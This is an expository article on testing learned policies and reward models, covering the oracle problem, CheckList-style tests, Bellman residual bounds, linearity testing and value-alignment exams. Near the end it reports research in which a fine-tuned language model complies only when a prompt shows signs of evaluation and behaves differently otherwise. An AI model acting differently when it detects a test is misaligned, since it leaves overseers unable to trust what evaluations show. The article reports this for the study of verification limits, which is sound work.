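# Testing learned policies and reward models with many narrow tests

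## Why the correctness of a learned component is hard to check

A policy is a function that chooses an action in each situation. Examples include a thermostat's switching rule, the neural network that steers a walking robot, and a language model, whose actions are words. Programmers can write a policy as explicit rules, but a learned policy comes from training, which adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its choices score well. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text. Developers use its scores to train a policy or to choose between several policies.

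People who rely on a learned component want it to behave correctly on every input, including inputs nobody anticipated. A property that a correct component must satisfy on every input is called a correctness invariant. Testers can rarely check an invariant of a learned component directly, so they run a battery of narrow tests and interpret the results together. Each test checks one specific behaviour, and a failure points to a particular fault. How strongly passing every test supports the invariant depends on why it couldn't be checked directly. A sorting program shows the mildest form of this difficulty.

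### Checking one run and checking all runs

The invariant of a program that sorts numbers is that its output is in non-decreasing order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs equally often in both. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) work out how much computation it takes to check this on a single run. One pass over the output is enough to check the order. Checking the permutation from scratch takes about as much work as sorting, but it takes less work if the program also returns a certificate listing the input position of each number in the output. One more pass then confirms that the numbers match and that no position occurs twice. This can be done without trusting the sorting program or looking at its code.

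It also requires no stored right answer. In Brown University's *Sortacle* (2025), a programming assignment, students test functions that sort people by age. Two people of the same age may come out in either order, so a test that accepts only one list will sometimes fail a correct program. The students therefore write a function that checks whether the output is correctly related to the input. Such a function is an oracle, the software engineering term for whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test is right or wrong.

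All of this concerns a single run. There are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, roughly 10^96, so nobody can run a program on each. Passing many tests doesn't show that the program works on the rest. The Brown assignment mentions a sorter that fails only on lists of exactly 19 elements, as an example of a perverse program that its staff promise not to use.

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it can take a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a proof covering 1,000 lines of compiler code that was itself 10,000 lines long and took an expert more than a person-year. Such proofs follow the program's logic step by step, but a trained network has no steps that a programmer designed for a purpose. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* (2025), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, lists formal verification of such models' invariants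 as early work, with small networks as the example.

A sorting program is easy to check on any one input but hard to check on all of them. A learned policy can be hard to check even on a single input.

### Two definitions of a correct policy

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. A state describes the situation. The policy, written $\pi$, picks an action there (or a probability for each action). The environment then moves to a new state and pays a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The value of the policy from a state $s$ is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

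$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{the expected value of } \; r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action taken in $s$, $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and sets how fast later rewards lose weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. $V^{*}(s)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$. The policy's regret in $s$ is $V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which is how much less reward it earns from there than the best policy would. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, comparing a decision with the best one available in the same context.

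A policy $\pi$ is correct within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $V^{\pi}(s) \ge V^{*}(s) - \varepsilon$ for every state $s$. A policy that violates this inequality in even one state is incorrect.

Researchers in AI planning, the field that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, use a version that identifies the particular states at fault. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as a bug if some other policy does better from there. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) defines this in terms of cost, so that $s$ is a bug if $c^{\pi}(s) > h^{*}(s)$. Here $c^{\pi}(s)$ is the cost of running the policy from $s$, infinite if the run never reaches the goal, and $h^{*}(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan from $s$. A policy with no bugs corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0$.

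Under this definition, a failure that no policy could have avoided is not a bug. Earlier test methods searched for any run that ended in failure, so they could count a failure against a policy even when the starting position made it unavoidable. The objective of the test may also differ from the objective of training. For example, a driving policy may have learned to save time as well as to avoid crashes, but a tester can still count only the avoidable crashes, because avoiding them is the essential requirement.

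A state can also be a bug even though the policy chooses a good action there, because the policy goes wrong later in the run. Steinmetz and colleagues considered defining bugs as single bad choices, but rejected the idea because of a small example. Two states are each one step from the goal and also connect to each other, and the policy moves back and forth between them forever. If only reaching the goal counts, each move belongs to some successful policy, since the goal is still one step away afterwards. Yet this policy never reaches the goal, so good choices in every state guarantee a good policy only under further conditions.

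### Why one state can already be too hard

In a deterministic setting, $c^{\pi}(s)$ is easy to compute by running the policy and adding up the costs. The other side of the inequality is hard to compute. To see why, suppose we add a "wait" action, which changes nothing, to an arbitrary planning problem. A policy that always waits has infinite cost from any non-goal state, so such a state is a bug exactly when some plan reaches the goal from it. A procedure that could decide, for any policy and state, whether the state is a bug would therefore also decide whether a plan exists.

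Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, a standard formal language for planning problems. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) explains that a problem is PSPACE-complete if an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in its size and every other problem in that class reduces to it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) notes that deciding whether a plan exists within a given length is also PSPACE-complete. A tester faces essentially this problem when checking whether a policy that reaches the goal could have reached it in fewer steps.

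These are worst-case results, and planning programs do solve many large problems. But as Steinmetz and colleagues point out, learning a policy makes most sense where planning is infeasible, so the optimum tends to be too hard to compute in the states a tester cares about.

Showing that a policy is suboptimal in a given state is usually easier than showing that it is optimal there. A lower-cost plan, if it is short enough to write down, works like the sorting program's certificate, because anyone can simulate it and add up the cost. There is usually no comparably short proof that no lower-cost plan exists. Testers can therefore confirm some bugs without planning optimally, for instance by comparing the policy's results on two related states, but they can seldom rule out a bug in a given state.

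Reward models raise a different obstacle. Developers typically train one on human comparisons, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes. People see two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$ and mark the better one, and the network learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

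where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between scores enters. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the predictions as they were, a point that *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes explicit. Under this form of training, then, it makes no sense to ask whether 3.2 is the right score for an answer. A tester can ask which of two answers should score higher, and somebody has to know.

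### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before machine learning made it common. They call it the oracle problem, the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. Generating inputs is a separate and often easier task. The Carnegie Mellon slides illustrate this with a function that factors numbers. Any large number will do as an input, but the tester then has to know its factors. The tester can avoid this problem by multiplying some primes and asking the function to recover them. No similar method exists for a model that looks for cancer in scans, and a randomly generated image comes with no diagnosis.

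Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle with a hypothetical one that always gives the right verdict. The real oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle leads to false passes, in which a faulty component passes a test. An incomplete one leads to false alarms, in which a correct component fails. False passes also occur with a perfect oracle, because the fault may lie on an input that the test never tries, such as a list of 19 elements. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge each case, which is slow and expensive.

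The best reward a learned policy could achieve is usually unknown or too hard to compute, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from the Test*. They trained a rival agent on records of the tested policy's behaviour and looked for starting states from which the rival earned more reward. Across five simulated control tasks, they found an average of 2,518 such cases per task in agents they describe as well trained. Any margin counted, however small, and many cases may share a cause, so the figure is not a count of separate faults. It still suggests that a policy can perform well overall and yet have room to improve in a great many states.

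### What an average hides

The usual way to evaluate a policy is to run it on ordinary episodes (complete runs from a start state to an end) and average the reward. This estimates the policy's value averaged over start states, weighted by how often each occurs. Correctness in every state is a much stronger condition. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values from 0 to 100, an average regret of 0.001 looks negligible. But a policy would have the same average regret if it were optimal from 99,999 in 100,000 starts and earned 0 out of a possible 100 from the other one. Ten thousand random episodes would miss that start about nine times in ten.

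Uesato and colleagues (2018) argued in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that standard evaluation is very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, however much harm it does. The Machine Learning in Production slides give the example of a spam filter that deletes alerts from banks. Such alerts may be a small share of all mail, so deleting them harms users but hardly lowers the filter's accuracy.

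### Three kinds of narrow test

Narrow tests avoid both problems because the tester chooses the inputs deliberately and asks only questions whose answers the tester can know. The usual division into three kinds comes from language processing, where *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called CheckList. The method borrows from unit tests, which are small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code, and from metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs. The paper's clearest examples concern sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates below are those of Google's commercial service at the time.

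The simplest kind of test has a known right answer. For example, "I didn't love the food" is negative, and a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the object produces many sentences like it. The sentiment analysis service got 76.4% of them wrong.

Another kind of test checks that an output stays the same when it should. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment, so nobody has to label the tweet. The service failed on 20.8% of these tests.

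The last kind of test checks that a change to the input moves the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Adding phrases like this made it more positive, by more than a small margin, in 34.6% of cases.

Tests that compare two outputs in this way rely on a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the outputs on two related inputs must compare. It can be used even when neither right answer is known. Metamorphic relations also apply to policies. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that lands a spaceship and should use more thrust when gravity is doubled. They also stress that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a classifier that answers "neutral" to everything passes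 every place-name test and every "You are lame." test. A badly chosen relation can also flag correct outputs as errors. The rule that negation flips the sentiment would raise a false alarm on "This aircraft is not private", which is as neutral as the sentence without "not".

CheckList's failure rates date from 2019 and 2020 and do not describe today's language models, but the gap they revealed between average accuracy and specific behaviour is still relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the sentences containing negation in a standard evaluation set. The same models failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Some of these failures may come from the change of subject, since the models had trained on film reviews, but a model that understands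 negation should handle it on any subject.

The method also helps people find faults. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who had CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those without. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) has since adapted the approach to large language models. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) used it on an agent that plays a real-time strategy game, and AI researchers identified previously unknown flaws in the agent's reasoning.

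If a set of such tests together implies the invariant, a component that passes them all must be correct. CheckList's tests do not imply it. When the commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail so simple a test.

Tests may also no longer detect faults after retraining, which can unintentionally change behaviour. Microsoft's sentiment team had added new examples to its benchmarks after each round of fixes and had a separate benchmark for negation, but a session of about five hours with CheckList still revealed many bugs that the team had not known about.

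## When passing local checks proves the whole property

Sometimes a small set of checks implies the whole invariant. A list of ten numbers is in non-decreasing order if no number is larger than any number after it. Checking this directly means comparing 45 pairs, but comparing the nine pairs of neighbours is enough because $\le$ is transitive (if $a \le b$ and $b \le c$, then $a \le c$). All nine comparisons must succeed, though. In the list 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, eight of the nine neighbouring pairs are in order, but 25 of the 45 pairs are not.

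Researchers have proved similar results for value functions, linear functions and robots' reward functions. Each proof relies on assumptions that serve the same role as transitivity. If a tester can't confirm that these assumptions hold, passing the local checks is evidence for the whole property but doesn't prove it.

### Checking a value function one state at a time

Many learning algorithms train a value function $V$, which estimates the optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ of each state. Computing $V^{*}$ directly is usually too hard, but it satisfies an equation that links each state only to the states one step later. This is the Bellman optimality equation:

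$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^{*}(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next states that the action can lead to. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

A tester can put the estimate $V$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to get $TV(s)$. The gap $|TV(s) - V(s)|$ is the Bellman residual at $s$. Computing it takes the rewards and transition probabilities of the actions available in $s$, and the estimates for the possible next states, so each residual is a narrow test that doesn't require knowing $V^{*}$ or the best policy.

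Suppose that the residual is at most $d$ in every state, and let $e$ be the largest error $|V^{*}(s) - V(s)|$ in any state. Replacing $V^{*}$ with $V$ on the right-hand side changes the result by at most $\gamma e$, because the value of the next state is off by at most $e$ and the discount factor multiplies it. Since $V^{*} = TV^{*}$,

$$|V^{*}(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; |TV^{*}(s) - TV(s)| + |TV(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \gamma e + d.$$

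This also holds in the state with the largest error, so $e \le \gamma e + d$, which rearranges to $e \le d/(1-\gamma)$. If the residual is zero everywhere, $V$ is exactly optimal.

What matters in the end is the policy. The greedy policy $\pi$ for $V$ picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in $TV(s)$. Taking one step with $\pi$ and then collecting the estimated value $V$ yields exactly $TV(s)$, which is within $d$ of $V(s)$. The same argument, with $\pi$'s action in place of the maximum, shows that the policy's true value $V^{\pi}$ is also within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of $V$. Both $V^{*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ are that close to $V$, so

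$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2d}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{in every state.}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value error is at most 1 and the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 10, so the regret is at most a fifth of the maximum value.

Calculating the bound from the value error alone discards some of this information. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that a greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ when the value error is at most $e$. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) bound $e$ by $d/(1-\gamma)$ and substitute it to get $2\gamma d/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 18 in the example, on a scale that ends at 10. Singh and Yee refer readers to Williams and Baird (1993) for tighter bounds based on the residual.

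Many trained policies are separate networks that may not choose the greedy action. Covering them requires one more local check, that the policy's action falls short of the best one-step result by at most $\eta$ in every state. The regret bound then grows by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the bound in the example rises from 2 to 2.5.

The proof also needs the discount factor to be below 1. Take the pair of states from the previous section, each one step from the goal and connected to each other, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, an estimate of 1 in both states has zero residual, and so does an estimate of 5. With the estimate of 1, going to the goal and going to the other state look equally good, so a greedy policy may move back and forth forever and earn nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going to the other state is worth only 0.9, so the greedy policy goes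 to the goal.

Singh and Yee point out that a small loss of discounted reward can be the difference between reaching a goal and never reaching it. If a reward of 1 lies 50 steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$, its present value is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches it has a regret of only about 0.005. The bound rules out such a policy only if the residual is below about 0.00026 in every state.

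Checking every state is feasible in small problems and in some large ones with a known structure. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) describes a way to find the largest residual without listing the states, for problems whose states consist of many variables and whose value function is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on only a few of them. The computation also identifies the state with the largest residual, and *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) recommends using that state to decide what the value function is missing. This method can't be used on a neural network that reads camera images.

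The bound may also be pessimistic. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that the policy's loss is proportional to the square of the residual when estimates are close enough to the optimum and certain stability conditions hold. Halving the residual would then cut the guaranteed maximum loss to a quarter. But a tester would first have to establish the stability conditions, which concern the unknown optimal policy.

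### What a small average residual leaves open

A tester who cannot check every state can average the residual over a sample of recorded states instead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) examined how informative this average is in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. They studied estimates of the value of a fixed policy rather than of the best one. The equation is the same except that the policy's own action replaces the maximum, and the bound $d/(1-\gamma)$ on the value error still holds.

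The simplest example from Fujimoto and colleagues has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The records contain only the move from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the estimates are 9 for $s_0$ and 10 for $s_1$. The residual at $s_0$ is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so the estimate for $s_0$ passes every check the records allow, yet it is wrong by 9. Multiplying both estimates by a thousand would leave the residual at zero. They prove that this can happen whenever the records lack a state and action that the policy may reach from a recorded one.

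Errors can also cancel when no state is missing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of $100 - 99 = 1$ everywhere. An estimate that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low is a hundred times more accurate, but its average absolute residual is also about 1, so the average can't distinguish the two. In general, if the largest residual is $d$, the largest value error lies between $d/(1+\gamma)$ and $d/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 1$, the range is about 0.5 to 100.

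Both effects appeared in experiments on five simulated robot tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues took an expert policy for each task and trained value functions on records from increasingly noisy versions of it. One training method minimised the squared residual directly. On the humanoid task, its average squared residual fell from 1.11 on the expert's own records to 0.07 on the noisiest records, while its value error rose from 6% to 63% of the average true value. Another method fitted each estimate to a target from an earlier copy of the network. On the noisiest records, its average squared residual was 484 but its value error was only 10%, so choosing the method with the lower residual would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

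An average residual can bound the average value error if the states come from the right distribution. The value error at a state equals the expected discounted sum of the signed residuals from that state onward under the policy. If the average absolute residual is $c$ over the states that the policy visits, weighted by the discount, then the average value error over those states is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. The error at any one state can still be much larger, just as a policy with a high average reward can still fail in rare cases.

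The right distribution is harder to get when finding a good policy than when evaluating a given one. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) compares minimising the residual with maximising average reward directly. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, it concludes that the residual is informative only if the sampled states match those the optimal policy would visit.

### Testing whether a function is linear

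For some properties, a random sample of local checks is enough to prove that a component is nearly correct. The classic example is Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld's test for linear functions. A function $f$ that takes a string of $n$ bits and returns one bit is linear if $f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, where addition is bit by bit, with $1 + 1 = 0$.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) shows that this local equation determines the form of the whole function. Every string is a sum of strings that each contain a single 1, so applying the equation repeatedly gives $f(x)$ from the function's values on those $n$ strings. A linear function therefore returns 1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1. There are $2^n$ such functions, one for each subset.

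The test draws $x$ and $y$ at random, runs the program $f$ on $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks whether $f(x)+f(y)=f(x+y)$. Let $\delta$ be the share of all inputs on which $f$ differs from the nearest linear function. A single check passes with probability at most $1-\delta$. If $\delta = 0.1$, one check passes with probability at most 0.9, and 50 independent checks all pass with probability at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The 50 checks use 150 values of $f$ however long the input strings are, even though there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs for 100-bit strings.

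The proof is short once the outputs are written as $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 0 and 1. For each subset $S$ of the bits, let $c_S$ be the share of inputs on which $f$ agrees with the linear function for $S$, minus the share on which it disagrees. The largest of these numbers belongs to the nearest linear function and equals $1 - 2\delta$. O'Donnell and Tan derive two facts about them: their squares add up to 1, and a random check passes with probability $\frac12 + \frac12\sum_S c_S^3$. Since no $c_S$ exceeds $1 - 2\delta$,

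$$\sum_S c_S^3 \;\le\; (1-2\delta)\sum_S c_S^2 \;=\; 1 - 2\delta,$$

and so the probability of passing is at most $\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\delta) = 1 - \delta$.

Sampling works here because wrong values cannot be consistent with each other on a large scale. If a tenth of the values are wrong, at least a tenth of all possible checks fail, and a random sample will soon include a failing check. Bellman residuals lack this property because a region of wrong values can be mutually consistent, with the only violation in a state that the sample misses.

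A pass does not show that the function is exactly linear. Each of the three inputs in a check is uniformly random, so a check fails with probability at most $3\delta$. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states bounds of this kind in both directions. A function that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes 50 checks at least 98.5% of the time. The distance also counts all inputs equally, so the wrong inputs could be the ones users send. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) belongs to research on testers that work when the inputs follow some other, unknown distribution.

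Passing the linearity check also doesn't show that the function is the intended one. A program that always returns 0 passes every linearity check. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld dealt with this, using the function that returns the remainder of $x$ after division by $R$. A program that returns the remainder of $2x$ instead always satisfies the linearity equation. The tester therefore adds a neighbour check, which requires the output to rise by 1 when the input rises by 1, wrapping round to 0 at $R$. The faulty program fails this check every time because its output rises by 2.

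The same algebra can repair a program that is right on most inputs. For a Boolean linear function, a tester can find the correct $f(x)$ by drawing a random $y$ and using the program to compute $f(y) + f(x+y)$. Both $y$ and $x+y$ are uniformly random, so if the program is wrong on 10% of inputs, both values are right at least 80% of the time for any $x$. Taking a majority vote over 50 draws reduces the chance of a wrong answer to at most about one in 8,000. The tester can also identify which linear function the program is close to by computing corrected values for the $n$ strings with a single 1, and can then compare those values with the intended ones.

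Warmbrand gives a complete tester for multiplication modulo $R$. It passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails one that is wrong on at least one in 16, each with any chosen level of confidence. Between those rates, it may pass or fail the program. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 6,900 linearity checks and 190 neighbour checks. The corrector then splits each factor into two random parts, adds up the four partial products and takes the most common answer over about 55 rounds. Warmbrand stresses that the tester must not simply compute the product with another program, since two programmers often make the same mistake.

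Blum and Kannan (1995) developed the related idea of a program checker in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A checker checks whether a program's output on one given input is correct, and may run the program on other inputs to do so.

All these methods require a known identity that relates the right answer on one input to the right answers on random others. Arithmetic has many such identities. No comparable rule gives the right steering angle on one road from the right angles on several random roads, so we cannot correct a driving policy that is right in 90% of situations by taking a vote among its outputs.

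### Checking a robot's values with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for a short test that could prove a policy correct in every state. They compare it to a driving test that any robot can take. They call a robot exactly aligned with a human if its policy has zero regret in every state under the human's reward function.

They assume that the human's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as whether the robot is standing in mud. The human's reward for a state $s$ is $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and the robot's is $w' \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of $s$, $w$ is the human's weights, and $w'$ is the robot's.

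Now take a state where the human's best action is $a$ and some other action $b$ is worse. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected total of each feature, with later steps discounted, if the robot takes $a$ and then follows the human's best policy. Define $\Phi(s,b)$ likewise. The robot's weights also favour $a$ over $b$ if

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

This inequality is called a half-space constraint because it divides the space of possible weights in half along a flat surface and allows only the weights on one side. The exam contains one such constraint for each state and each pair of a best and a worse action, and the robot passes if its weights satisfy all of them.

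In a small example, each route has two features, the number of dry cells and the number of muddy cells. The human's weights are $-1$ for a dry cell and $-10$ for a muddy one. The robot faces only three choices, each between two routes to the exit. The example omits discounting to keep the numbers whole.

| Choice | Better route (dry, muddy) | Worse route (dry, muddy) | Constraint on the robot's weights |
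|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | $3w'_1 - w'_2 > 0$ |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | $-2w'_1 > 0$ |
| C | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | $w'_1 - 2w'_2 > 0$ |

A robot with weights $(-2, -30)$ scores 24, 4 and 58, so it passes, although its weights differ from the human's. A robot with weights $(-1, -2)$ scores $-1$ on choice A and fails. This failure shows that its weights penalise mud too little to justify a detour of three dry cells.

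Choice C is unnecessary. Its constraint equals twice the constraint for A plus two and a half times the constraint for B, so any weights that satisfy A and B also satisfy C. Brown and colleagues remove such redundant constraints with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. They take out one constraint at a time and compute whether any weights allowed by the others could violate it. If none could, they discard it. This can reduce a test for an environment with thousands of states to a handful of constraints.

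To see why passing is proof, suppose each state has a single best action for the human. If every constraint is positive, then departing once from the human's policy and then returning to it always scores worse under the robot's own reward. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal. Because every departure here is strictly worse, the human's policy is also the only optimal one. A robot that maximises its own reward must therefore follow the human's policy everywhere, including in states that no remaining question mentions.

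Brown and colleagues also state the result for states with several equally good actions, but it can fail there. Suppose a robot can go to a place worth 2 to the human, or to a junction that leads left or right to places worth 1 each. If the human's policy happens to turn left at the junction, the only constraint compares the first place with the left one. A robot that values the first, left and right places at 2, 1 and 10 satisfies this constraint, but it goes to the junction and turns right. A tester can prevent this by also requiring that actions that tie for the human tie under the robot's weights. Routes with identical feature totals tie automatically.

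It also matters that the inequalities are strict. A robot whose reward weights are all zero scores exactly 0 on every constraint. If 0 counted as a pass, this robot would pass every exam, even though every behaviour is optimal under its reward.

### How few questions the exam needs

Instead of reading the robot's weights directly, the tester can solve for them using the robot's rewards in at most $k$ suitably chosen states, where $k$ is the number of features. The tester can also ask the robot to rank pairs of trajectories (sequences of states), and each answer gives another half-space constraint on the weights. Correct answers to all the ranking questions prove alignment if every set of weights that produces them also satisfies the original constraints.

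Brown and colleagues give the example of a gridworld in which a robot moves across an island surrounded by water. The human's reward is 50 for the goal, $-1$ for an ordinary cell and $-50$ for a water cell. Two ranking questions are enough. The first checks whether the robot would rather go to the goal than walk over more ordinary cells, and the second checks whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

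People can seldom write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues built exams for a driving simulator from answers to comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They first used a hidden reward function in place of a human to supply the answers. Removing duplicates, redundant questions and questions where the two trajectories were nearly equal in value cut one exam from 100 questions to six, and those six classified every candidate reward function correctly. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy little.

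The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. "Correctly" here therefore means only that the six questions gave the same result as a much longer test of the same type. The researchers did not measure the regret of the resulting driving policies in every state.

When the researchers themselves provided the human answers, the best accuracy was 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing, since roughly half of the candidates were aligned. They had labelled each candidate by judging whether one of its optimal trajectories seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a sensible policy rarely reaches. Some of the 28% may therefore be labelling errors, and the pilot is only weak evidence of how well such exams work for people.

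Brown and colleagues also prove a result that covers many environments at once, provided the tester can design the test environments. In each state, the robot can stay put forever or take a gamble between the human's best and worst states. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The robot should stay in one environment, where the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and gamble in the other, where the chance is 65%. If it does both, its own value for that state lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Passing this check in every state bounds the robot's regret in all environments with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions differ. The tester needs only two environments but must see the robot's complete policy in each, so the number of choices to check still grows with the number of states.

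### Why the exam needs a rational robot and shared features

These proofs extend from tested to untested situations only because the robot bases all its answers and actions on a single reward function. Brown and colleagues call such a robot rational, meaning that in every state it takes an action that is optimal under its own reward. Without that assumption, a robot could rank every pair of trajectories correctly and then choose its actions by some unrelated criterion.

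Rationality alone does not rule out any policy, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. The strict constraints rule out the zero reward, and the proof works only when both conditions hold.

The shared features are just as essential. In the mud example, suppose the robot's reward also includes 20 points for every cell with a puddle, but no tested route has a puddle. The robot passes the tests and later walks in circles through puddles to collect the points. The constraints cover only the known features, which don't include puddles.

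Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as needed, such as the last layer of a neural network, and that methods exist for robots to detect when their features cannot explain what a human wants. This makes the assumption less restrictive for a robot designed with the exam in mind, but it helps less with a finished network whose internal features nobody has matched to human ones.

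Often the tester can only put the robot in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment if the policy may choose at random. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of picking it 100 times in a row. Even a policy that picks uniformly among four actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right ten times in a row. Exact verification would be possible in a finite environment if the tester could read the policy's action probabilities in every state.

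For this setting, Brown and colleagues offer heuristics that select informative states and check whether the robot takes an optimal action there. In random gridworlds, the heuristics passed every aligned robot but also some misaligned ones. The most accurate heuristic was nearly perfect, but it needed more questions than another that passed more misaligned robots. The exams based on weights or rankings made no errors, as the theory predicts for robots that satisfy its assumptions.

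Brown and colleagues left relaxing the rationality assumption to future work. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that when policies may also respond to signs of a test, such as the style of the prompts, two policies can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can tell them apart, so finite testing can only narrow the possibilities to a group of policies that comply under test conditions. This holds whether a model uses such signs strategically or has merely overfitted to them.

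To show that such a policy can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. This constructed example doesn't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary models, but it is enough to invalidate a proof, which must cover every policy the tester has not ruled out. Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would take information beyond inputs and outputs. A robot's reward weights, which the tester can read in the simplest version of Brown and colleagues' exam, would be information of that kind.

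### A rule for telling sufficient checks from necessary ones

A check is necessary if every correct component passes it. A set of checks is sufficient if only correct components pass them all. These properties are easy to confuse because each check in a sufficient set can look exactly like one that is merely necessary.

A tester can test whether a set of checks is sufficient by first describing the class of components that could be under test, such as all functions from strings to bits, or all robots that maximise a weighted sum of six known features. The tester then tries to construct an incorrect member of that class that passes every check. One such member proves that the checks are not sufficient. Good candidates are a component that always gives the same output, a reward that is zero everywhere, and a component that is right on the tested inputs and wrong on all others. The first of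 these satisfies most metamorphic relations.

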